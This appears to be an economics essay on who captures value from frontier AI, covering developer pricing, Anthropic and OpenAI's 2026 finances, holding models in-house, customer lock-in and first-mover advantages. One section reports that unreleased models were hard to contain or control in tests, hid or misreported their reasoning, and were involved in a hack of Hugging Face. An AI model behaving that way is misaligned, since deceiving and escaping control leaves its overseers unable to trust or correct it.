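A developer can therefore charge high prices and still keep little of the money. If it has to spend most of its margin on staying ahead, that money goes to chip companies, data-centre owners and researchers. It could report large profits by cutting its research budget, but only until its rivals caught up.

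A lead is also worth more to some customers than to others. A drug company might gain thousands of dollars from a slightly better answer, while a shop that wants help with routine emails might not notice the difference. Nathan Lambert, whose forecast Narayanan and Kapur discuss, expects customers doing the most advanced work to pay high prices for products built on the leading models, and everyone else to use open models. Developers could then earn a lot from a small part of the market even if most AI became very cheap.

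### What earlier innovators kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They kept about 7% at first, but their share shrank over time.

Nordhaus used this result to question the share prices of the late 1990s. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy", which made up about 5% of output, rose from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If the companies responsible could keep 90% of the resulting gains, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Investors were acting as though innovators would keep nearly all the gains, although innovators had kept very little in the past.

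The 2.2% is an average across many industries and decades, and some innovators kept far more. It is also a share of the gains, and political influence may depend more on the absolute amount. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2.2%, they would earn $220 billion a year. Split equally among three companies, that would be more than $70 billion each, which could put them among the richest companies in the world.

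Innovators often lose profits to companies that own something else the customer needs. Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to turn the invention into a useful product, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service.

His best-known example is the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to image the inside of the body. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* describes how EMI, a British company that also sold records and films, developed it. The scanner was a success, but hospitals needed training and technical support as well as the machine. EMI had little experience of providing these and lost out to GE Medical Systems, an imitator that had such experience. In a passage quoted in *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*, Teece said his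 aim was to show how "a fast second or even a slow third" could do better than the company that came up with the product.

An insurer that wants AI to settle claims also needs complementary assets: chips and a data centre to run the model, past claims to check it against, a licence to sell insurance and customers who trust the company. Anthropic and OpenAI supply the model but rent much of their compute, while the insurer already has the records, the licence and the customers. If several models can do the job, the insurer is in a strong position to bargain.

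Narayanan and Kapur cite a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, who expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and the companies that put models to use. Google is better placed than most developers because it owns data centres and can add its models to products people already use.

Teece's argument is weaker if imitation is hard. If a developer's model could do something no rival model could, the developer could make insurers compete for it. The developer would still need their records and licences, but less than they would need the model.

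### Developers' finances in late 2026

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

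Anthropic's return to an operating loss is weaker evidence of competition than it might seem. The company blamed the loss on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes convertible into Anthropic shares.

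Competition shows up more clearly in prices. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers' growing use of the models added roughly ten times as much, so lower prices slowed revenue growth but didn't stop it.

The same filing listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that the spending is spread over about two decades and includes $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

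Anthropic's customers have made much smaller promises in return. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It has been offering businesses lower prices if they agree to a minimum spend over several years. These deals would make its income more secure, but the discounts give some of the value to customers.

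*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a later annualized revenue figure of $81 billion and the company's warning that growth may slow. At that rate, Anthropic could pay the $70 billion due for compute over the next year and have about $11 billion left for salaries and everything else. If prices fell by a quarter and usage didn't rise, revenue would drop to about $61 billion, which would not cover the compute.

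Anthropic's share sale went ahead on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares had sold for $83 and finished the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

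Investors evidently expect large profits. If they wanted Anthropic to earn 4% of a $1.5 trillion valuation each year, it would have to make $60 billion annually. Nordhaus's work on the 1990s is a reason to be cautious about such expectations.

A high share price also makes shareholders rich before the expected profits arrive. Anthropic's early shareholders can sell to later ones, and the company can spend the money it raised on compute or on buying other businesses. If the profits never come, the later shareholders will bear much of the loss. Developers and their owners can therefore gain wealth during the transition even if selling model access turns out to be a poor business.

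Buying Anthropic's shares gives the public little control over the company. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally but has no claim on profits. A company that the founders own holds this share, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. New shareholders can receive much of the future profit without deciding how Anthropic uses its technology.

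OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

That loss excludes $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI had also cut the price of its latest models to attract business customers, as Bertrand would expect a competitor to do.

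In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. That profit was nearly three times Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Profit or loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 25 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
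| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 3 cents loss |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss, before pay in shares | $1.09 loss |

Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, currently makes far more from AI than these two developers do. But part of what it receives is investors' money. OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue, so it had to cover the difference with savings or money from investors and lenders. Much of Nvidia's profit may therefore reflect what people hope AI will earn, and chip orders could fall if those hopes faded.

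A few quarters of accounts can't show who will profit in the long run, because a developer building a lasting business and one that must spend indefinitely to keep up with rivals would both report high research costs today. A period of falling research spending would provide better evidence. If prices then stayed well above running costs, developers would have more pricing power than Narayanan and Kapur expect.

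### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Competition can be weak in one part of the AI industry and fierce in another. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the industry into three layers, from bottom to top: infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud computing), models, and the applications that people and businesses use. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with companies, investors, economists and officials, and doesn't predict which layer will profit most.

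In the pricing example, $5 of the leader's $25 goes to the compute supplier. When the rival catches up and the price falls to $5, the supplier still receives $5 and the developer makes no profit. A compute supplier can do well whichever developer is ahead, provided it doesn't face the same kind of competition.

A cloud company has to pay for chips out of its $5, and how much of that goes to Nvidia depends on how easily the cloud company can buy chips from someone else or design its own. If strong competition among chip companies brought the running cost down to $2, the rival model would also be $3 cheaper, so the leader in the first row of the table could charge only $22. The leader would still make $20, and the customer would get the saving. Cheaper chips would also reduce developers' training costs and perhaps bring in more customers, but rivals would benefit in the same way.

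CNAS finds meaningful concentration in both infrastructure and models, and warns that deals between companies in the two layers may increase it. A supplier may invest in a developer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute. Their stakes gain value if Anthropic prospers, and they can still charge it for data centres if competition erodes its profits. Comparing developers' profits with suppliers' can therefore understate how much the same few companies gain from both.

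The future of the model layer is less certain. CNAS asks how demand will divide between open-weight and closed models, and how many customers will settle for AI that is "good enough". To those customers, the $100 model is worth almost no more than the $80 model. The leading developers would then have to earn their money from the remaining customers, who might be few but willing to pay a lot.

Companies that sell applications gain when models become cheap, but they have competitors too. If ten companies offer nearly identical software for settling insurance claims, they will pass most of the saving on to insurers. An application company can keep more of it if it already holds its customers' records or if their staff use its software every day.

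CNAS also warns that if one company came to dominate any layer, it might become too big to fail, and the government would find it harder to protect national security interests. Low prices might speed up that dominance if they drove weaker competitors out of business.

Developers can also use their models themselves instead of selling access. CNAS lists a developer's own operations as a market for its models, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. A developer that uses a model to improve its own products doesn't have to offer that model at a price its rivals can undercut.

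## Keeping the best models in-house and entering customers' markets

A developer that knows better than its customers what to do with a model may earn more by keeping the model for its own use than by selling access to it. How much more depends on how quickly customers, consultants and rivals learn what the developer knows.

### What developers know

Developers' staff see new capabilities before anyone else. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff who work with such a model can start designing products for it months before other software companies know what it can do.

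Developers also learn how to direct models and check their work. The Spanish bank BBVA spent months trying to build an AI tool for analysing credit risk, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese news report by 赵 that draws on the Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI engineer then showed the bank a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is a founding partner of the OpenAI company that sells this kind of help, so it isn't a neutral source, and its own team might have reached the same accuracy with a few more months. Still, the improvement was large, and it came from knowing how to use models rather than from a better model.

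The engineer in this story was a forward-deployed engineer, someone who works closely with a client and rebuilds its work around AI. The job began at the software company Palantir. Two people who work in AI deployment describe the job in 虎嗅网's *AI部署浪潮下FDE角色崛起* (2026). The engineers visit clients at important moments, such as the start of a project and the final tests, and otherwise work remotely. They need technical skill, experience with customers and the patience to handle several vague projects at once. They also have to stop clients from making common mistakes, such as neglecting their data or using AI for every step. Reconciling a company's accounts, for example, should give the same answer each time, so ordinary software should do the calculation.

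Outsiders can acquire a good deal of this expertise. Now that BBVA's staff have seen agents check other agents, they can reuse the design without paying OpenAI. Developers have bought much of their own expertise from other companies. OpenAI's deployment company, DeployCo, started in May 2026 by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm that brought about 150 engineers. It then bought Northslope. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) presents that purchase as a bet that helping businesses use AI matters more than better models. Anthropic has a similar joint venture, Ode, with Blackstone and other investment firms. Ode has about 160 engineers and took over a startup called Fractional AI, according to *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) reported that Ode later bought a consultancy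 as well. These small firms had expertise to sell, so people must be able to learn to apply models without building them.

Consultants are learning too, partly with OpenAI's help. It is putting $150 million into a network of partners that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. The partners will help OpenAI find customers and install its products, but they will probably also learn much of what its engineers know. The people 虎嗅网 interviewed expect demand for advice on AI to grow for three to five years. They think most of the value after that will come from firms that carry out the changes themselves.

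Experienced engineers can also leave, and they are expensive to keep, so they receive some of the income from their expertise. A survey of 1,500 forward-deployed engineers found that median pay at leading AI companies was $485,000 a year for senior engineers and $725,000 for the grade above. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) reported in June that all three companies are competing to hire them.

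The advantage of early access to a new model is much harder for outsiders to gain, because they can't practise on the model until they're allowed to use it. But this advantage ends when the developer releases the model or a rival matches it.

### Selling products that compete with customers

AI developers have begun to sell the kinds of software that their customers build. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes a case in programming. Cursor, a popular coding tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models, and its maker was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025, Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. About a year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held more than 70% of it.

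A developer that competes with its own customers has a smaller cost advantage than it seems to have. Suppose its own product can do a task for $5, while other companies pay it $25 for the same task. If its product takes a customer from one of those companies, the developer loses the $20 it was making on each task. It makes more money only if it also charges for the rest of the product, such as the software people work in and its links to their files. The advantage is larger against a product that runs on another developer's model, because then the developer has no sale to lose.

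Anthropic moved into legal and financial work in February 2026 with tools that automate routine, document-heavy tasks. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software and information to these professions, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms and banks will still want an outside supplier to monitor and check the software they depend on. The share price falls reflect investors' fears and don't measure how many customers switched.

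Developers also have a threat they can use. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to build competing models. Anthropic has cut off access at least three times:

- In 2025, it cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy.
- In August 2025, it cut off OpenAI, which it said had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch.
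- In January 2026, it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own work.

All three cases involved a rival developer, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic would cut off an independent company just because its application competed with Anthropic's. But Anthropic was preparing to sell Claude Code to the same customers as Windsurf, and its terms would allow it to cut off independent competitors too. A company that lost access could still move to another leading model or a cheap open-weight one from China, as Brookings points out. The threat would be much more serious if all the leading developers enforced similar rules at once, or if one of them had a model nobody else could match.

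Placing engineers with clients is another way to move beyond selling access. DeployCo has raised $4 billion from investors led by the private-equity firm TPG, and OpenAI keeps control of it. Ode is part of a $1.5 billion venture. One to five engineers usually work with a client, for a few months to several years. This business can't grow as fast as software sales. If 500 engineers each brought in $1 million a year, they would earn OpenAI $500 million, less than a week's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Their work may matter more because it leads clients to use the models and makes it harder for them to leave.

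The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that Ode wants clients to pay for results. This would tie its income to the value it creates instead of the cost of computing. Narayanan and Kapur explain why such contracts are hard to write. If a client pays for each customer complaint that AI resolves, the client has a reason to combine several problems into one complaint, and the supplier has a reason to close complaints without fixing them. Engineers who know the client's business could help measure results properly, but the supplier would be paying them to do it.

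The most ambitious product is a "digital worker", an AI agent that joins a team and takes on continuing duties. Narayanan and Kapur think Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first release from a major AI company designed this way. Companies spend far more on wages than on software, so the potential market is enormous. But the salary an AI agent replaces only sets an upper limit on its price, and that limit will stop mattering once a rival offers a similar digital worker.

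Companies in other industries have tried this move into services with mixed success. IBM became a services company as computer hardware turned into a commodity, and eventually sold its personal-computer division. Telecoms companies tried for years to do more than carry other people's data but failed, and the profits went to the companies whose applications used the networks.

### When holding a model back pays

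A developer could go further and refuse to sell its best model. It would keep selling older models and use the new one to build products, or whole businesses, that others couldn't copy.

Suppose an AI developer could make $200 million a month above running costs by selling a new model (10 million tasks at $20 profit each). Its older model is no better than its rivals', so it would lose all of this profit if it held the new one back. The developer also plans to sell software that settles insurance claims. If everyone can buy the new model, competing software will be nearly as good, and the developer will make $100 million a month from its product. If it keeps the model to itself, it will make $500 million. Exclusive use therefore adds $400 million a month, but only from when the product is ready, which takes six months, until a rival catches up.

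If the lead lasts *L* months and *L* is more than 6, the developer gives up 200 × *L* million dollars in sales and gains 400 × (*L* − 6) million. The two are equal when *L* is 12.

| Months until rivals catch up | Lost profit from sales | Extra profit from the product | Net result of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.6 billion | $0 | $0.6 billion loss |
| 6 | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion loss |
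| 9 | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| 12 | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| 18 | $3.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion gain |

With these numbers, keeping a model in-house isn't worthwhile if the developer's lead is less than a year. The worst case is that a rival catches up just as the developer's product is ready, because the developer has then given up six months of sales for nothing.

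A developer could shorten this wait by designing the product while it is still testing the model for safety, when it couldn't have sold access anyway. If that leaves only three months of work after testing, holding back breaks even with a lead of six months. If the customers it signs up stay loyal and bring in another $600 million after rivals catch up, the original break-even lead falls from 12 months to 9.

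The more a developer could earn by selling access to its model, the less attractive it is to keep the model in-house. If access sold for $400 million a month instead of $200 million, the insurance product could not make up for the lost sales, however long the lead lasted. This is a serious problem for the strategy because a developer can sell access to a general-purpose model to thousands of industries at once but can enter only a few itself. It would need several very profitable products, or one extraordinarily profitable one, to make up for the lost sales.

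Running an in-house business costs more when computing capacity is scarce. If Anthropic's data centres are full, the business uses capacity that Anthropic could have sold. It would then have to bring in more from each dollar's worth of computing than the nearly $7 that customers were paying in the first half of 2026.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* gives advice that at first seems to contradict the table. It recommends that developers sell their models at a high markup if only one or two have a long lead, and sell products instead if several are roughly level. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lead is fairly narrow, might do best by keeping their top models in-house and building products that competitors can't match.

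The disagreement is partly about what "lead" means. A lead can be small and still last a long time, but the price of access depends on how large the lead is, so a developer whose model is only slightly better than its rivals' gives up little revenue by withholding it. Withholding looks most attractive when the lead is too small to charge for but lasts long enough to build something with the model.

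In many markets, though, customers who won't pay extra for a slightly better model won't care much about a slightly better product either. The strategy works best where a small advantage decides who gets nearly all the profit. In share trading, for example, the owner of a model that analyses company reports a little better than other traders' models can buy an underpriced share before the price rises. If every trader has the same model, they all bid at once and the opportunity disappears. Selling the model would therefore reduce the total profit from trading, as well as the developer's share of it. Drug discovery could be similar, because the first company to patent a molecule can exclude the others.

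But developers aren't necessarily good at running other businesses. The owner of a shopping centre normally rents space to a clothes shop instead of opening one, because the shopkeeper knows more about selling clothes. A developer that discovered a promising drug would still need years of clinical trials and people who knew how to run them. Unlike a landlord with a good site, who can charge high rent, a developer with close rivals may not be able to charge much for access to its models.

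Developers could hire people with the missing skills or work with investors who already own suitable companies. The people 虎嗅网 interviewed describe investors buying old-fashioned businesses and rebuilding them around AI to cut costs and find new revenue. Several of the firms behind DeployCo and Ode buy companies as their business, so the developers already have partners who could do this. The developers would then share the profits with the investors.

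### Why developers still sell their models

Keeping its best models in-house would be very expensive for Anthropic. In early 2026, most of its revenue came from selling other companies access to its models for use in their software, according to Narayanan and Kapur, although Claude Code was growing fast. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, so it could offer a new model only there and keep most of its income.

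Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would cover its compute commitments for nearly two years at the coming year's rate, though it would leave nothing for salaries. So a lack of cash doesn't force Anthropic to sell every model immediately. But shareholders who paid for rapid growth might react badly to a fall in revenue, and customers who had to leave might not come back.

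Rivals are a bigger obstacle. If OpenAI kept its best model and Google sold one almost as good, insurers and software companies would buy from Google. OpenAI would lose those sales, and its own products would still face strong competition. According to Big Technology, there may soon be five, six or seven developers near the frontier, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can afford to care less about profits from AI. Even if they all wanted to stop selling, each would be tempted to take the customers the others turned away.

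Established software companies would also resist. Microsoft can add AI to programs that offices already pay for, so the AI looks free. Customers' data often sits in systems from companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers can't easily reach it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of hoarding models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quotes. In August, he repeated his worry that a few companies or people could control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). These statements would make a change of policy embarrassing, but they don't prevent one, and they are easy to make while selling models is more profitable than hoarding them.

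Releasing a model can look generous but also serve a commercial purpose. In an October 2022 email from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Releasing a model is therefore not good evidence that a developer has stopped trying to stay ahead.

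### Unreleased models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are already holding back their strongest models, and they and their staff cite safety reasons. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could fix these problems, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

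The sources are anonymous, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed in its reply that stronger models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is for AI companies to keep future frontier models in-house and let outsiders use them only through products, for example in science or business. Big Technology suggested nearly the same arrangement as a way to make money. A company that adopted it for safety could still gain an advantage over its customers.

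How a company used a withheld model would reveal more about its motives. If it mainly cared about safety, it would limit what its own staff could do with the model, let outside researchers test it, and release it after fixing the problems. If it wanted commercial advantage, it would have less reason to accept those limits and might use the model to enter one new market after another. Keeping a model in-house is also not a complete safety measure. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

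Nothing in Mills's account suggests that either company is withholding a model to take over its customers' markets. Employees instead fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety and release models too soon. Commercial pressure in late 2026 therefore seems to favour selling. The companies can still benefit from what they withhold, above all if it speeds up their own AI research. They also don't decide everything alone. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" in talks with US officials before it released new models in July (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

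### Making it costly to leave

A developer that makes its customers dependent on it can keep charging high prices after losing its technical lead. Suppose a rival's model does the same $100 task for $5, but switching would cost a customer $15 million in new software, retraining and lost time. If the customer expects to run a million tasks, that is $15 a task. The present supplier can charge up to $20 and make $15 a task above running costs, even though its model is no better.

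Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to pursue this kind of lock-in. The most promising of the several methods they consider relies on what builds up around a model as a company uses it: memory of past conversations, document collections, custom instructions and whole business procedures. These may be hard to replace even if the model itself is easy to replace. A digital worker would make the lock-in worse, because it would learn how each team does things and could become the only place where some of that knowledge was kept. Narayanan and Kapur warn that the company could then be unable to get rid of it.

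But developers don't control all of this. Much of the data remains in older software, and open standards could make it easy to swap the agents that connect one system to another. In that case, the companies that assemble the agents, and their clients, might keep most of the value.

Contracts can also bind customers to a supplier, as Anthropic's minimum-spend deals do. But big companies bargain over such clauses, and competition authorities can review them.

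A developer's products would be harder to leave if they became more useful as more people used them, as Windows did when other companies wrote programs for it. OpenAI tried to create a marketplace with its GPT store but didn't succeed, and Claude has too few add-ons to keep customers from leaving. Customers' data could have a stronger effect if developers used it to train better models. Most businesses are reluctant to allow this, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a developer may need only one willing customer in each industry. An insurer that accepted a large discount in return for its records could help train a model that its competitors would want to use.

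Lost skills could have a more lasting effect, because they remove the human alternative that limits what a developer can charge. If an insurer's staff stop settling claims themselves, few of them may still know how after some years. The remaining staff may also have learned to work with only one developer's agents. Workers also lose bargaining power when they no longer know how to do a task.

People also grow attached to particular models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Customers may be unable to judge the quality of work such as legal advice even after they receive it, so they may stay with a supplier they trust when a cheaper one is just as good.

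Lock-in doesn't favour AI developers in particular. Microsoft and Google have sold office software for years and know how to keep customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from some of the companies they compete with. AI might also make switching easier, if agents can rewrite the software that ties a customer to its supplier.

### Portability, interoperability and equal access

Narayanan and Kapur want rules on lock-in before customers become dependent. Portability rules would let a customer take its stored memory, documents and procedures to another supplier in a usable form. Interoperability standards would let agents and software from different companies work together. Rules could also require suppliers to tell customers in advance what leaving would cost. If these rules cut the cost of moving in the example from $15 million to $3 million, the most the current supplier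 could charge would fall from $20 a task to $8.

Portability has limits, because a file of instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and no file can restore skills that staff have lost. The rules would therefore work better if customers also kept some people who could do the work, or regularly tested a second supplier's agents on that work.

Companies that build applications on other companies' models need a different protection, because being able to move their data doesn't help if every leading developer refuses to serve them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, recommended a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and Brookings supports it. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still sell Claude Code, but it couldn't cut off one coding company without a good reason while serving similar ones.

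The same rule might not cover a model that the developer sells to nobody. If Anthropic kept its best model for its own products, it would still be treating all outside customers equally. To prevent this, the law would have to count the developer's own product teams as customers. It would then need an exception for developers with real safety concerns, and regulators would find it hard to judge from outside whether those concerns were genuine.

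American law currently offers little help. The Supreme Court has held that even a monopolist doesn't necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with competitors, and Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to change this soon. Competition regulators in the United States and Britain are watching the AI industry, but Narayanan and Kapur think the regulators have focused too much on its lower layers, such as chips and models, and too little on the products built on top.

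Large customers can partly protect themselves by insisting on portability before they sign. A small insurer or law firm usually has to accept the standard contract, so it would gain the most from a legal right to take its data when it leaves.

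## How long a lead in AI lasts

In the insurance example, a developer gained by keeping its best model in-house only if rivals took more than a year to catch up. Recent leads have been much shorter. About two months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, anyone could download a model that did roughly as well on general tests. Whether leads stay this short depends on what a company gains by going first, and on how quickly others can copy or outspend it.

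### What first movers gain

The usual starting point is Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 paper *First-Mover Advantages*. It lists three ways being early can help a company: a lead in technology, control of scarce assets, and customers who would find it hard or expensive to switch.

Six months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model was still well ahead of every other, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI had improved its models too and still ranked first, but only narrowly.

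Compute is the main scarce asset in AI. A newcomer without long-term contracts would have to pay the higher short-notice prices that Anthropic has faced.

Switching costs can protect a company after it loses its technical lead. In November 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, although their models were nearly as good. But that protection had limits, since Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026.

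### What followers gain

Montgomery and Lieberman also list the advantages of coming second. Followers can use what the first company paid to discover, and they enter when it is clearer what works and what customers want. A change in technology may give them a chance to enter the market. The first company may also be slow to adapt, which economists call inertia.

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several other developers released their own within months, some using much less computing power. It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, though the figure for o1 is largely guesswork.

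Once o1 was out, other developers also knew that the approach worked, so they could spend heavily on it without worrying that it might fail. Similarly, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although the company had published limited information about it.

Google is the closest thing to a case of inertia in AI. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to bet on large language models. Korinek and Vipra write that the models' rapid rise caught Google by surprise. But Google had the money, data and chips to recover from its slow start.

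### How often pioneers kept their markets

Early studies seemed to show that pioneers did very well, but many left out the pioneers that failed. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1993 study in which Golder and Tellis went back through the firms' histories. They found that nearly half of the true pioneers had failed, and that earlier researchers had counted successful followers as pioneers instead. Pampers, for example, was not the first disposable nappy.

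Another problem was that many studies measured success by market share. The first company in a market starts with all of it, so it can keep a large share for years without making much money. In 2003, Boulding and Christen looked at profits instead and found that, on average, being first reduced them over the long run.

Suarez and Lanzolla concluded that pioneers are most likely to stay ahead where both the market and the technology change slowly. A later study of European mobile phone companies fits this. The pioneers of second-generation networks had higher market shares and profits than their followers, but lost both advantages when third-generation networks arrived.

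This is discouraging for a pioneer in AI, where a new generation of models arrives every few months. But it doesn't settle the matter, because companies that go first tend to differ from those that follow, and a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of being early. Lieberman doubts that researchers can ever fully answer the question. Social networks and online games are exceptions to the general pattern. Each new user makes them more useful to the others, so even a quick follower struggles to draw people away.

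### Why the market for models could tip

Such markets often tip, meaning that one or a few companies end up with nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for AI models could tip too, though they found fierce competition in it at the time.

Their first reason is the cost of training, which a developer with more customers can spread over more sales. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a task to run. A developer that sells 50 million tasks has to charge $25 for each to break even, while one that sells 500 million has to charge only $7. Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, plan holidays and answer questions about health.

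If the cost of staying at the frontier rises faster than the market grows, fewer developers can afford it. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year above running costs, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year to keep up, so the market can support six developers. If the market doubles but the cost triples, developers together have $120 billion to cover costs of $30 billion each, so the market can support only four.

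Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether sales or spending on computing would rise faster. At Anthropic, sales have recently grown faster. Its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while its third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier. But some of that revenue may have been taken from other developers, so the whole market has probably grown more slowly.

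Data from users could strengthen the leader further. A developer with more customers gets more questions and corrections to train on, and may then attract still more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback, which makers of downloadable models rarely see. Korinek and Vipra say, however, that such data is not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even favour a follower. If the first million corrections improve a model much more than the tenth million, the smaller company gains more from each new customer.

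They were also concerned about ties between developers and large technology companies. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models, which gave it a way to hurt OpenAI. Google and Meta could train on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while companies with valuable data were restricting outsiders' access to it. A newcomer might therefore need a wealthy partner, which could then set the terms of the partnership.

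Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the comparison with social networks is weak in one respect, because ChatGPT is hardly any more useful to someone when a neighbour has it too. Without that network effect, market tipping depends mainly on costs, which a company with enough money can pay.

### The competitors since 2024

The count of 16 developers is out of date, because GPT-4 has long since stopped being a useful standard. At the time of the count, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic were the top four in a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of answers. People would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time.

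Some smaller companies were already dropping out. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was a major reason for these deals.

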